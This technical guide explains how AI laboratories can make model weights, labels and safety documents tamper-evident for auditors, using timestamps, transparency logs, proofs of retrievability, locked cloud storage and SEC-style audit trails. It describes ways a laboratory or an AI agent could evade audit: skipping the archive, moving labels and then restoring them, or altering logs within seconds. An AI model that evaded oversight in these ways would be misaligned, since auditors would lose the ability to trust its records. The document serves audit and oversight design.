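Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked on this problem around 1990, including the case where the timestamping service is dishonest. One of their solutions chained the hashes from all customers so the service could not insert a back-dated one. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) replaced the chain with a tree and proposed printing its root in a newspaper every day. Libraries keep newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places. Such schemes can fail even when the hash function is sound. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*,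 by Just, demonstrates an attack by colluding parties on Haber and Stornetta's scheme, so a laboratory has good reason to use an established service.

Timestamps stop a company from making a record look older than it is, but not from making it look newer. Suppose a company learns in March that a model is dangerous, releases it in May, and wants to claim it learned only in June. It can have the March report stamped again in June and show only the second stamp. Oprea and Bowers index the archive by each document's hash, which lets a company prove that a document was not there before a given date. An auditor could ask the company to prove that the report was not in the archive by May, and the company could not do so. This check catches only exact copies, because changing one comma gives the report a new hash.

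A laboratory can show that a test ran after a certain date by including something nobody could have predicted earlier, such as that morning's share prices.

The hash function that protects the files may be broken before their lock expires in 2036. Bayer and colleagues propose timestamping a file together with its old timestamp, using a newer method, before anyone breaks the old method. Timestamping the old timestamp alone is not enough, because it contains only the old hash, and a forger who had broken the hash function might be able to make another file that matches it. The laboratory therefore has to retrieve and read all 2 TB again. It can't do this for a checkpoint it has deleted, so a hash kept without its weights would lose its value as evidence if SHA-256 were ever broken.

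### Publishing the root in a log

Even with signatures and timestamps, the laboratory could keep two sets of records. On the same day in 2026 it could sign one root for the weights it tested and another for a modified version, and in 2028 show the auditor whichever suited it.

A *transparency log* is a public list that only grows. If auditors reject any signature without a log entry, the laboratory can't use both roots without publishing both. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* says the purpose of Sigstore's log, Rekor, is to prevent anyone from producing a signature and then hiding it.

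The log is itself a Merkle tree, with entries in place of chunks, and its operator signs a new root as it grows. The operator can prove that an entry is in the log in the same way as the laboratory proves a chunk. It also has to prove that it hasn't rewritten anything. Suppose an auditor saved the log's root on Monday, when it had three entries, and again on Friday, when it had seven. In Crosby and Wallach's design the operator sends five hashes:

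- one for entries 1 and 2 together
- one for entry 3
- one for entry 4
- one for entries 5 and 6 together
- one for entry 7.

The auditor can compute Monday's root from the hashes for entries 1 to 3, and Friday's from all five. If the operator had changed or removed one of Monday's entries, the operator could not find five hashes that produce both roots.

The operator might still show one log to the auditor and a different one to everyone else. Outside *witnesses* guard against this. Each witness keeps a copy of the latest root it has seen, and signs a new root only after checking that the new log contains the old one. If the auditor requires signatures from 8 of 12 witnesses, an operator can get enough signatures for two versions of the log only if at least four witnesses sign both. Transparency.dev, a site for people who build such logs, explains that witnesses don't judge the entries.

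Someone outside the laboratory has to read the log, because, as Crosby and Wallach say, a log nobody examines gives no protection. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people easily forget one of the necessary checks and still believe they have verified the log. For a model archive, the auditor should look up every entry under the laboratory's identity and ask about anything unexpected, such as a second root for the same release.

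Rekor's second version no longer supplies signed timestamps, so the signing software gets them from a separate authority. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the project will periodically freeze the current log and start another, and users should store the proof of each entry alongside the signed file. The laboratory should keep the proof, the timestamp and the public keys with the package's receipt, because the 2026 log may no longer be online in 2036. Sigstore had not yet built in witnesses when it launched this version, so a laboratory that finds no witness signatures in its proofs should also deposit its roots with another outside party.

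A company that runs its own storage can also run its own log. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, added one to a web service for encryption keys in fewer than 500 lines of code. But the witnesses then have to be independent of the company. A team at Google operates several, but they would be of little use for auditing Google. The team's development witnesses are only for testing and may disappear without notice, according to Transparency.dev.

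### Proving that the file still exists

If the laboratory deletes the weights in 2027, their root stays in the log, and nobody notices until the auditor asks for the file in 2028. Asking the laboratory for the file's hash every month wouldn't reveal the deletion, because the laboratory can keep the 32-byte hash after deleting the 2 TB file.

An auditor can instead request chunks at random. The laboratory has to return each one with its 480-byte proof, and it can't predict which chunks the auditor will request. Suppose 1% of the chunks, about 312, are missing. Each request then has a 99% chance of landing on an intact chunk. The chance that 300 requests all do so is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of detecting the loss. With 460 requests the chance rises to about 99%, as Ateniese, Burns and colleagues calculate in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*.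 For a given percentage of missing chunks, these probabilities hardly depend on the size of the file.

However, each answer gives the auditor some of the model's actual weights. At 300 chunks a month, an auditor would hold about 69% of the model after ten years. Ateniese and colleagues avoid this by storing a short tag with each block of data. The storage operator combines the requested blocks and tags into one answer of slightly more than 1,000 bits, which the auditor can check without seeing the blocks. Ten years of monthly answers come to about 15 KB, far too little to reveal a model.

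The design assumes that a customer makes the tags with a secret key and then gives the file to a storage company it doesn't trust. In an audit, the laboratory is the customer, and it is also the party under suspicion. If it knew the key, it could make valid tags for fake blocks. The auditor therefore has to make the tags, which requires one-time access to the weights.

A spot check rarely finds a small loss. If one chunk of 32 million weights is missing, 300 requests have a 1% chance of hitting it, and monthly checks for ten years would still have a 31% chance of missing it. *Error-correcting codes* solve this by adding redundant data from which software can rebuild the missing parts. For example, the laboratory could divide the file into groups of 128 chunks and compute 12 extra chunks for each group. Software could then rebuild the group from any 128 of its 140 chunks. This takes 9% more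 storage.

The code repairs small losses and the spot checks reveal large ones. *PORs*, the paper by Juels and Kaliski that introduced these "proofs of retrievability", gives an example of each. If a storage company corrupts three random bits, the auditor probably won't notice, but the code can restore the file completely. If the company corrupts 20% of the file, the code probably can't repair the damage, but each request has a one-in-five chance of exposing it, so hundreds of requests will almost certainly expose it.

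The laboratory must not know which chunks belong together. Otherwise it could destroy a group by deleting 13 of its chunks, far too few for spot checks to find. Ateniese and colleagues hide the grouping with encryption and a secret shuffle, so here too the auditor has to hold the key. Someone without the key can only delete chunks blindly, and would have to delete a great many before any group became unrecoverable. In the example, a random loss of 1% of the chunks has less than a one-in-a-million chance of destroying any group.

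A simpler method may suit an archive of a few dozen models. The auditor first picks 120 secret keys and computes a hash of the file combined with each key. Every month the auditor reveals one key, and the laboratory has to compute the matching hash. It can't do so without the whole file, and a single changed bit gives the wrong answer. Juels and Kaliski describe this method but reject it for general use because the auditor has to store a value for every check and the operator has to read the entire file each time. Neither is a serious problem here, since the keys and hashes take up less than 8 KB and each reading costs a few dollars at Deep Archive's rates. The method can't repair a damaged file, which would have to be restored from a second copy.

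With any of these methods, the laboratory can pass every check and still refuse to hand over the file, as Juels and Kaliski acknowledge. The auditor therefore also needs a right of access.

### Retired models and the file of zeros

*Proof of retention*, a 2026 proposal, would apply such checks to retired models. A developer would register a fingerprint of the weights when it archives them, then regularly publish a short proof that it still has the file. Outsiders have no such way to check Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of its released models. The proposal is mainly about trust between developers and AI models, and a long public record of preservation is also meant to reassure later models.

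The author also raises the main objection, that a company could register a file of zeros and keep it, and every later proof would still be valid. In response, the author suggests having an outside auditor inspect the original file and certify that it is a real model.

The inspection has to show that the registered file is the model the public service runs. The auditor could load the weights from the file, send several hundred prompts to both that model and the service, and compare the answers. This works only while the service is running, so the laboratory should register the weights at release rather than at retirement, when the service may already be gone. On the same visit, the auditor can set up the secret keys for later checks.

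A neutral party could instead run a training platform like the prototype from Vandendriessche and colleagues, who suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back it. Frontier laboratories are unlikely to train their models there soon, so an inspection is more realistic.

### What a published hash reveals

Nobody can work backwards from a hash to a model's weights, but anyone who has a file can check whether it matches the hash. This helps a thief prove to a buyer that stolen weights are genuine. It also lets outsiders guess the contents of short records. If the laboratory publishes the hash of a file that contains only "43 of 250 attempts passed", a rival can hash all 251 possible scores and see which one matches. The laboratory can prevent such guessing by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and can give the auditor the number later.

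The timing of entries can reveal more. A burst of new roots in April suggests a release in May, and the number of roots shows roughly how many models the laboratory is testing. In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) warns of a similar leak in medical records, where a larger entry may point to a scan or a long clinical note. Kao proposes making all entries the same size. A laboratory can go further and publish one root every Monday, covering everything in its archive, whether or not it has added anything. Outsiders then learn nothing from the schedule, but the public record dates each file only to the nearest week.

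Proofs also reveal roughly how large a model is. A 15-hash proof for a 64 MB chunk implies a file of 1 to 2 TB, which means roughly half a trillion to a trillion parameters. A laboratory that keeps its models' sizes secret should show these proofs only to the auditor.

### Public log, regulator or escrow

The laboratory could also deposit its weekly root with a regulator. In Oprea and Bowers's design, the outside party, which can be the auditor, does little more than store these short values. Ten years of weekly roots take about 17 KB. In *escrow*, the laboratory gives an independent holder the weights themselves.

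| | Public log | Root held by a regulator | Escrow of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders receive | 32 bytes a week | 32 bytes a week | The whole model |
| Who can detect a changed file | Anyone who has the file and its proof | The regulator and anyone it tells | The holder, by comparing copies |
| If the laboratory deletes its copy | The weights are gone | The weights are gone | The weights survive |
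| Main weakness | May reveal the laboratory's activity | The regulator could lose or replace a root | Another copy for a thief to steal |

Depositing a root with a regulator is more discreet than publishing it in a log, but everyone else has to trust the regulator. Both methods cost so little that a laboratory can use them together. If an official then replaced the deposited root, it would no longer match the public log, and the regulator would still have its copy if the log went offline.

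The proof-of-retention proposal describes its method as strictly safer than escrow because it creates no new copies, but this holds only for theft. A bankrupt or dishonest laboratory can stop publishing proofs, and by then the weights may be gone. An independently held second copy of released weights is a form of escrow, and it matters most when a company runs its own storage, because nobody outside can stop a deletion. If a model is so dangerous that a stolen copy would be worse than a lost one, the laboratory should instead keep the weights in one place, publish the root, and let the auditor check regularly that the file still exists.

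## Give staff working copies they can change

Training programs constantly overwrite, rename and delete files, so they work badly on storage that forbids all three. The usual solution is an unlocked *scratch area* where staff can change files freely, plus a step called *promotion* that copies selected checkpoints into the locked archive. The archive helps an auditor only if someone promotes every model that matters, including the altered versions staff make later.

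### What breaks when a training job writes to locked storage

Suppose a laboratory's training job writes to a bucket that locks every file on arrival by default. The table shows what happens in S3, in a Google bucket without versioning, and in an Azure container with a container-level lock.

| What the job does | Amazon S3 | Google Bucket Lock | Azure, container level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites a file | Succeeds, and the old version stays | Fails with error 403 | Fails, even after the lock ends |
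| Deletes an old checkpoint | Appears to succeed, but the data stays | Fails with error 403 | Fails until the lock ends |
| Renames a file by copying it and deleting the original | Both copies stay, one of them hidden | The copy succeeds and the deletion fails | The copy succeeds and the deletion fails |
| Stops halfway through a checkpoint | The finished files stay | The finished files stay | The finished files stay |

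S3 causes the least disruption. Because the job runs normally, staff may not notice the mistake until they see the bill.

Programs often save a file under a temporary name and rename it when it is complete, so that nobody loads half a file. Amazon's connector for PyTorch, a widely used training library, has to imitate renaming on S3 by copying the file to the new name and deleting the old one, according to AWS's *Source code for s3torchconnector.dcp.s3_file_system*. A locked bucket would keep the old copy, but PyTorch renames only a small metadata file, so this wastes little space. Orbax, a checkpoint library for Google's JAX software, by default saves a whole checkpoint in a temporary directory and then renames the directory. If software imitated that by copying, each 14 TB checkpoint would leave 28 TB of locked data. For storage that cannot rename instantly, Orbax's *Atomicity* describes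 marking a finished checkpoint with a small "commit_success" file instead.

Permissions can also stop a training job. The identity that uploads to the archive should not be able to delete anything, but Amazon's connector renames a file by copying it to the new name and then deleting the original. If a job uses the upload identity, each rename will complete the copy but fail at the deletion. The connector tries the deletion three times and then reports an error to the training program.

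Many training tools delete old checkpoints automatically. Hugging Face's Trainer can keep only the most recent few, or only the one with the best score. On a locked S3 bucket, a tool set to keep five checkpoints appears to do so while hundreds more remain stored, hidden by delete markers. Some tools don't delete remote copies. An older version of MosaicML's training software, for example, deletes checkpoints only from the local disk.

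A file that points to the newest checkpoint causes a different problem. According to DeepSpeed's *Model Checkpointing*, the training library saves one by default, called "latest". S3 adds a locked version each time the file is updated. Google and Azure reject the second write, so if the program continues despite the error, "latest" still points to the first checkpoint. A job that crashes on day 80 could then restart from day one. Microsoft says Azure's container-level lock prevents overwriting even after the retention period ends, so someone would have to delete the file and create it again.

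Reusing a checkpoint's name is risky even without a lock. By default, PyTorch 2.7 gives a warning and then overwrites the existing checkpoint, replacing the weight files first and the metadata last. If the job crashes partway through, the old metadata is left describing a mixture of old and new weights, which may load without an error. A lock on S3 preserves the old files, so someone could reassemble the earlier checkpoint from their version IDs, but it also preserves the mixture.

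Retention policies have kept other software from finishing uploads. Percona's *CronJob backup retry is prevented by is prevented by Retention policy* describes a database backup from 2021 that stopped partway. The retries tried to delete the partial backup first, but Google's retention policy blocked the deletion, and the job ended with ten failed attempts. Thorn Technologies' *Retention Policy Issue* describes a file-transfer product that wrote an empty placeholder and then could not fill it until the retention period ended.

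Uploads to a locked bucket can also fail because they lack a checksum. According to the logs in *Unable to upload the artifacts to S3 bucket with Object lock*, S3 rejected uploads from GitLab, a software-development platform, for this reason. The GitLab user had suspected that a lock was blocking the removal of temporary files.

S3 does allow one kind of clean-up, which is deleting the parts of a large upload that never finished. The parts do not yet form an object, so no lock applies to them. AWS recommends a lifecycle rule that deletes them after a few days, and this rule is safe in an archive bucket too. In Google's parallel composite uploads, however, each piece is an object with its own retention period, and Google Cloud advises against setting retention on these temporary pieces.

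### What the mistake costs

Suppose a job saves a 14 TB checkpoint every two hours for 90 days and is meant to keep only the last five. Without a lock, it never stores much more than 70 TB. With a one-year default lock in compliance mode, all 1,080 checkpoints are still stored on day 90, taking up 15,120 TB, and none can be deleted until day 365.

The table uses the AWS list prices given earlier and assumes that the laboratory deletes each save as soon as it can.

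| Arrangement | Most data held at once | Total storage cost |
|---|---|---|
| No lock, last five saves | 70 TB | $4,800 |
| 30-day lock, standard storage | 5 PB | $320,000 |
| One-year lock, standard storage | 15 PB | $3.8 million |
| One-year lock, moved to Deep Archive after a day | 15 PB | $190,000 |

At its peak, the one-year lock in standard storage costs about $318,000 a month. An intermediate storage class also keeps files immediately available. AWS's *Amazon S3 removes 30-day minimum for transitions to S3 Standard-IA and S3* (2026) announced that files can move there on the day they arrive, saving up to 40%. Even then, the locked checkpoints would cost at least $2.3 million.

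Correcting the default lock does not unlock files already stored under it. If an engineer notices the mistake after ten days, the laboratory will have 1.7 PB that it cannot delete for a year. Keeping those files in standard storage for that year costs about $430,000, and moving them promptly to Deep Archive cuts this to about $20,000. The twenty checkpoints that an auditor might want cost about $3,300 a year in Deep Archive.

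### When the working copy no longer matches the archive

An unlocked working copy has the opposite problem. Staff keep improving the model after its release, and the archived weights gradually stop being the ones that customers use. Here is a possible history:

```
A  7c1e...04ba   released and archived, 10 March
B  d3f0...5b19   A, fine-tuned to refuse fewer
                 harmless requests, 2 April
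C  4470...ae3c   average of B (70%) and A (30%), 9 April
D  91ac...e07d   C, compressed to 4 bits per weight, 20 April
```

By May, customers are using D, but the archive contains only A. An auditor who retrieves A will find that its hash is correct and may find that it refuses dangerous requests. The auditor learns little about D from either result, because the fine-tuning may have weakened those refusals along with the unnecessary ones.

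The laboratory should therefore archive D and record its *lineage*, meaning the models it came from and the changes that produced it. For each change, the record should include the hashes of the parent and the result, the code and settings, any data used, and the name of whoever ran the job. At 4 bits per weight, a D with a trillion parameters takes up about 0.5 TB and costs $6 a year to store in Deep Archive, so the laboratory has little reason to keep only the record.

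An auditor can check much of a model's lineage by repeating the steps that produced it. Averaging two models and compressing the result are short calculations, and rerunning them with the same code should usually give the same hash. Repeating the fine-tuning is harder because it requires the data and the full training state. If C is an average of 30% A and 70% B, and the laboratory has kept A and C but lost B, the auditor can work out B approximately by subtracting 30% of A from C and dividing by 0.7.

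The job that changes a model should also write its lineage record. The prototype training platform from Vandendriessche and colleagues does this with in-toto, a framework that produces a signed record of each step in building software. They criticise a tool that compiles lineage records later from the uploaded files, because it cannot detect a substituted model or an unreported processing step.

### Promotion from scratch to archive

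In the usual arrangement, staff can read the archive but only a promotion service can write to it. The service works through these steps:

1. It takes the requested checkpoint off the clean-up script's list, so that the script leaves it alone.
2. It copies the files to the archive under a name that nobody has used before, and hashes each one as it reads it.
3. It checks the archived copy and uploads the manifest last, so that anyone who finds a package without a manifest knows it is incomplete.
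4. It sets the long lock and adds the lineage to the receipt.

The first step matters because scratch copies do not last long. If a job saves a checkpoint every two hours and keeps the latest five, it deletes each one after ten hours. Copying 14 TB at 2 GB per second takes almost two hours, so if a copy request waits in a queue overnight, the checkpoint could be gone before the copy finishes. Orbax also deletes an unfinished temporary directory if it needs that name for a new save.

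An engineer who wants to change an archived model copies it to the scratch area, changes the copy there and promotes the result to the archive as a new package.

### Movable labels

Staff load models using labels such as "production" or "candidate" so they don't have to type a hash each time. Each label points to one fixed package, and when the laboratory releases a new version, someone moves the label to the new package.

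Moving a label can mislead an auditor without changing any archived files. Suppose the label "production" points to package 12 in March. On 9 April someone moves it to package 13, which has weaker safeguards. On 1 June, the day before an auditor arrives, someone moves it back. Both packages are intact and locked, but the auditor sees only that package 12 is in production and may never ask about the 53 days when customers used package 13.

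Each label change needs its own entry in a locked log, recording the time, the old and new packages, who made the change, who approved it and why. On S3, the laboratory can store each label as a small file in a bucket with a default lock. Changing the label then creates a new locked version with Amazon's timestamp, and the list of versions serves as the log.

The laboratory should not keep labels in a model file's metadata on Google Cloud, because users can edit that metadata even when the file itself is locked. Azure's container-level lock also covers metadata, so staff could not change a label there.

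### When two people change the labels at once

If all the labels are in one file, one person can accidentally erase another's change. Suppose the file lists "production" as package 12 and "candidate" as package 13. Ana and Ben both download it. Ana changes "production" to 13 and uploads the file. A few seconds later, Ben changes "candidate" to 14 and uploads his copy, which still lists "production" as 12. His upload overwrites Ana's change, and neither of them sees an error.

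Without a concurrency lock, the store has to keep one of the conflicting writes. StorageGRID keeps the write it finishes last, regardless of which began first, according to NetApp's *Conflicting client requests*. A slow connection can therefore affect which label is kept.

A *conditional write* prevents this by telling the store to accept a file only if a condition holds. S3 supports two conditions, which AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* describes:

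- "If-None-Match" accepts the upload only if no current object has that name. It suits new packages, which should never replace anything.
- "If-Match" accepts the upload only if the object still has the ETag that the writer gives. An ETag is a short string that changes when the content does. This condition suits labels.

Ben's upload would look like this:

```
aws s3api put-object \
  --bucket lab-labels \
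  --key labels.json \
  --body labels.json \
  --checksum-algorithm SHA256 \
  --if-match "ETAG-FROM-BEN'S-DOWNLOAD"
```

S3 rejects Ben's upload with error 412 because Ana's upload changed the ETag. Ben's program then downloads the file again, reapplies his change and uploads the result. AWS simulated three programs updating one shared file this way. One succeeded immediately and the others received errors, but all three changes eventually went through.

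These features are fairly new. AWS added the first condition to S3 in August 2024 (*Amazon S3 now supports conditional writes*, 2024). CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, added a conditional rename operation to its object store in January 2026 and later extended the conditions to ordinary uploads. A real rename operation also helps in a scratch area, since training tools no longer have to imitate one by copying.

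Even when other programs use conditional writes, a single script that leaves out the condition can still overwrite a file in the archive. The laboratory can prevent this with a bucket policy that rejects unconditional uploads, which AWS has supported since November 2024 (*Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations for S3*, 2024). The policy can require "If-None-Match" for packages and "If-Match" for labels, but the laboratory has to create the label file before the policy takes effect, because "If-Match" fails when there is no file to compare.

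S3 also treats a name as free if a delete marker hides the object. Someone could hide package 13 and upload a different model under its name, and "If-None-Match" would allow it. The original stays locked, but anyone who requests it by name gets the substitute. Labels should therefore point to a manifest's hash and version ID rather than its name.

With large files, S3 checks the condition only when the upload finishes, so two promotion jobs can each send all 40 GB of the same file before one receives error 412. The job that receives the error should compare hashes before accepting the existing file as its own upload, because the file might come from an earlier attempt with different weights.

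### What registries and versioning tools add

Many laboratories already manage versions and labels with a *model registry*, a catalogue of models and their versions, or with a tool that tracks versions of large data files. MLflow and Weights & Biases include registries, while DVC and lakeFS are data-versioning tools. DVC and the Hugging Face Hub, a website for sharing models, build on Git, the program most developers use to track changes to source code.

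| Tool | What counts as a version | Movable labels | How data can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | A numbered entry under a model's name | Aliases, such as "champion" | Users with permission delete the entry |
| Weights & Biases | A numbered set of files | Aliases, including an automatic "latest" | Users with permission delete the version |
| DVC | A small file in Git that contains the data's hash | Git branches and tags | A clean-up command deletes data that no selected Git version uses |
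| lakeFS | A snapshot of a whole repository | Branches and tags | A clean-up job deletes old data under rules that an administrator sets |
| Hugging Face Hub | A Git snapshot of the model's files | Branches and tags | The owner deletes the repository or collapses its history |

All five make versions hard to change by accident, which is enough for everyday work. But anyone with enough permission can still remove a version on purpose, so none of them replaces a retention lock. Storing their files in a locked bucket protects the files but not the catalogue, and the clean-up jobs in DVC and lakeFS would then have the same problems as a training tool that deletes old checkpoints.

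It is simpler to keep the registry in the scratch area and store each package's archive hash and version IDs in its registry entry. The archive should use its own SHA-256 hashes even if the tool already produces hashes. DVC, for example, has traditionally used MD5, an older method, and people can deliberately make two different files with the same MD5 hash.

### When promotion has to happen

A laboratory can leave most promotions to its staff's judgement, but four events should always trigger one.

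**Before an evaluation.** The test should run on weights that are already in the archive.

The laboratory would save a checkpoint to write-once storage before any deployment, including internal use. An internal model counts as deployed once it does real work outside a test environment. An AWS event hold suits a model that may stay in service for years, and the laboratory would lift the hold when it withdraws the model.

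After any change to a deployed model's weights, including fine-tuning, averaging, compression and small patches, the new version should be promoted to write-once storage before customers receive it. Storing frequent updates is affordable if they are small add-on matrices. A 4 GB update every hour adds up to about 35 TB in a year, which costs roughly $420 a year to keep in Deep Archive.

When an incident starts, engineers will want to patch the model or go back to an older version immediately, and either could destroy the evidence. They should first pause the clean-up of the scratch area, where useful checkpoints may be only hours from deletion, and make sure nobody deletes the files the servers loaded. They can then take the model offline or replace it while the promotion service copies those files. The service should also place a legal hold on the copies.

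### Who can skip promotion, and how a gap would show

Almost anyone with access to the scratch area and some processors can use a checkpoint without first promoting it to the archive. A researcher might run a quick safety test on an unpromoted checkpoint, and an engineer might install an urgent fix. An AI agent with an employee's access rights could do either. Managers could also tell staff to leave an awkward model out of the archive.

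The platform from Vandendriessche and colleagues records every job but bans users' own code, which would be unacceptable in a research laboratory that invents new training procedures every week. The researchers considered adding the recording to ordinary research tools instead, but decided that this would leave some steps unrecorded.

A laboratory can let staff change files freely in the scratch area and still get much of the benefit of write-once storage by checking weights before they are used elsewhere. The servers that run models for customers, staff or official tests would hash the weights as they load and refuse any without a receipt from the write-once store. Hashing 2 TB takes about 17 minutes at 2 GB per second, and much less if several machines share the work. Researchers could still experiment on other machines, but they could not report the results as official tests.

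Urgent fixes need an exception, since a strict rule could leave a dangerous model running until its replacement has been copied. Two people could approve the new version together once the laboratory has locked its hash, and the promotion service would then have 24 hours to archive the files. The approval should go into the label log.

An auditor can look for skipped promotions by comparing three records:

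```
server log     9 April 02:14   loaded 4470...ae3c
label log      9 April 02:20   "production" moved to 4470...ae3c
receipt       11 April 10:05   4470...ae3c archived
```

Here the model was in use for more than two days before it reached the archive, so the laboratory should be able to produce the emergency approval. If there were no receipt, the laboratory would have deployed a model it never archived. Lineage can also reveal a gap, for example when a record lists a parent model for which the archive has no package.

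An administrator who controls the servers could switch off both the check and the server log, so the auditor also needs evidence that doesn't depend on either. During a visit, the auditor can pick several servers at random, watch staff hash the weights running on them, and look for each hash among the receipts.

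## Choose between a lock and a full audit trail

A laboratory can lock its weights permanently, but it has to keep editing its model registry, labels and safety documents. American stockbrokers faced the same conflict. For 25 years, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required them to keep electronic records in write-once form. In 2022 it decided to accept editable records too, provided the firm can recreate the original of anything changed or deleted.

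### Why the SEC accepted editable records

SEC Rule 17a-4 sets which records brokers must keep and for how long, for example six years for the daily record of trades and three for business correspondence. Paragraph (f), which dates from 1997, covers electronic records and used to require brokers to keep them in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. *FINRA Fines Firms for WORM Problems*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, attributes this partly to dishonest brokers who altered or destroyed order tickets to hide fraud.

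Trading systems update their records constantly, so some firms ran a second system just to hold write-once copies. Brokers told the SEC that these copies were static "snapshots" and hard to access. According to the SEC (2022), its staff usually accept records from a firm's everyday systems and ask for the write-once copy only when they suspect alteration.

In 2017 a group of trade associations asked the SEC to require only "appropriate systems and controls" for keeping records authentic and reliable, a looser standard like the one the futures markets regulator had just adopted. The SEC refused because that standard describes how a firm designs its system and gives an examiner no particular result to check. A lock and an audit trail both have what the SEC calls a "specific and testable outcome", because an examiner can check whether the firm can produce the original record.

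Likewise, an auditor can test an AI laboratory's promise to reproduce its model registry as it stood on any past date by picking a date and asking for the registry from that day. A promise of appropriate controls over the registry gives the auditor little to check.

Cost was also a factor. The SEC estimated that a write-once system for a large broker would cost $10 million to build and $1.2 million a year to run, compared with $1 million and $120,000 for an audit trail. The higher figures came from the trade associations that wanted the rule changed, so they may be too high. They are also for an entire separate record system. In cloud storage, two locked copies of twenty full training states cost about $84,000 for ten years, so an AI laboratory has little reason to choose an audit trail to save money.

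### What the rule requires

The current text is in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. A firm that chooses the audit trail has to keep each record for its full retention period, with a complete time-stamped trail that includes:

1. all changes to the record and deletions of any part of it
2. the date and time of each action that creates, changes or deletes it
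3. "if applicable", the identity of the individual who did so
4. any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original.

Firms can lock some records and keep an audit trail for others. Either kind of system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately, and have a backup or equivalent protection. It must also be able to export records in both a human-readable format and a common electronic format. A firm that uses write-once storage needs a separate log of who entered each record. An AI laboratory needs one too, because a lock preserves a file but doesn't show where it came from.

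The rule's audit trail covers only final records, which would suit an AI laboratory badly. A broker's system may update its list of trades all day, but only the finished daily record needs a trail. The SEC had proposed to cover "interim iterations" but dropped the phrase after firms asked what it meant.

For a safety document, the drafts may be the most revealing part. Suppose a laboratory has promised extra safeguards for any model that passes at least 15% of its attempts at a set of dangerous tasks:

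```
2 March  10:15   framework version 4 approved, threshold 15%
3 May    21:42   test ends, 43 of 250 attempts passed (17%)
4 May    08:40   draft of version 5 sent for review, threshold 20%
1 June   14:00   framework version 5 approved, threshold 20%
```

An auditor who has only the two approved versions can see that the threshold rose between March and June. The entry for the draft shows that someone proposed the change eleven hours after the model crossed the old threshold. The timing may have an innocent explanation, but an auditor who sees the entry knows to ask for it.

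A sensible compromise is to start the audit trail when the author first sends a draft to someone else for review. Recording every keystroke would go too far, since staff who expect an auditor to read their first thoughts may stop writing down their doubts.

The other detail is the phrase "if applicable", which the SEC added after a commenter pointed out that an automated process, not a person, often makes the change. Read literally, the rule may allow the trail to record such a change without naming anyone. That is too lax for a laboratory where AI agents edit files with employees' access rights. Each entry should identify the agent, the model it ran on and the employee who started the agent.

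### Who can hand over the records

A broker may refuse to produce its records, or may collapse, leaving no staff to find them. The rule therefore requires someone to sign an *undertaking*, a written promise to download the records for regulators if the broker fails to. The broker files the undertaking with its examining body, which for most brokers is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory organisation.

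Before the amendments, an outside party with its own access to the records had to sign the promise. Brokers complained that this exposed them to leaks and cyberattacks, and the SEC proposed having a senior officer sign instead. Other commenters objected that brokers have more reason to cooperate when an outsider can get the records without their help. The final rule lets each firm choose either kind of signer. An executive who signs can name up to two deputies and three technical specialists but remains responsible for the promise. An outside signer can't be affiliated with the firm.

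For an AI audit, the outside party is a better choice than an executive, who is part of the management being audited. The SEC can accept an executive because it has legal power to examine a broker's records at any time, but an auditor hired by a laboratory may have only a contract. An outside party could also act if the laboratory went bankrupt and its executives left.

The brokers' worry about leaks is more serious for weights than for trading records, because anyone who steals the weights has the whole model. The outside party could have full access to documents, logs and evaluation records, but be allowed only to load the weights on secured machines where an auditor can test them.

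Storage companies sign a separate undertaking. Cloud providers told the SEC that they could not promise to hand over records that customers had encrypted. The SEC replied that a provider can still block access to those records, and it created an alternative undertaking, in which the provider promises to "facilitate within its ability, and not impede or prevent" the regulator's access. A broker can use this alternative only if it can reach its records without the provider's help, including help with decryption. IBM issues its undertaking as a letter to customers who request it through a support case and make certain statements about their own position.

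A laboratory could ask its storage company for a similar letter that names the auditor. The letter should also cover what happens to the files if the laboratory doesn't pay its bills. The SEC interprets its rule as barring any contract that lets a provider withhold or delete a broker's records for non-payment. No such rule protects an AI archive. Microsoft, for example, applies its normal terms to locked files when a customer stops paying.

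### Fines without proof of tampering

In December 2016, FINRA fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for failing to keep electronic records in write-once form. The firms included parts of Wells Fargo and RBC Capital Markets (ThinkAdvisor, 2016). The failures affected millions of records at every firm and hundreds of millions at some, usually for long periods. Three of the firms also failed to keep some records at all. All 12 settled without admitting or denying the charges.

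FINRA fined the firms for leaving records open to alteration and supervising their storage badly. Its announcement doesn't mention any altered records. A rule with a testable outcome is easier to enforce, because an examiner can check in an afternoon whether a lock is on but may never be able to prove that someone changed an unlocked file two years ago.

But the fines averaged only $1.2 million per firm, which is what the trade associations said a large broker spends each year just to run a write-once system. On those figures, a broker could save money by ignoring the rule for a decade and then paying the fine, although it would also have to repair its systems and explain itself to customers. New York's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first breach of a safety framework is also a weak deterrent, since it applies to AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

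### What the Cohasset reports certify

Cloud companies support their claims about locks with reports from Cohasset Associates, a records-management firm. A typical example is the *Google Cloud Storage Compliance Assessment* (2023), which Google commissioned. Cohasset compared the features of Google's locks with each of the SEC's requirements. It relied on discussions, manuals and other documents, and the report lists no tests that Cohasset ran on the live system.

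Cohasset concluded that the locks meet the write-once requirement if the customer configures them properly and uses the strict mode. It did not assess the looser mode or the audit-trail option. AWS attaches the same condition, "when properly configured", to the Cohasset reports on Object Lock and three of its other lock products.

Proper configuration covers a good deal. Under the Google report, the customer is responsible for:

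- turning on the locks and choosing long enough periods
- protecting each record within 24 hours of its creation
- deciding who has which permissions
- keeping any encryption keys it manages itself
- paying the bills and keeping the account open.

An AI laboratory should not use the whole 24 hours for its test logs. A broker's staff may have little reason to alter a trade on the day they make it, but an AI agent can alter a log within seconds.

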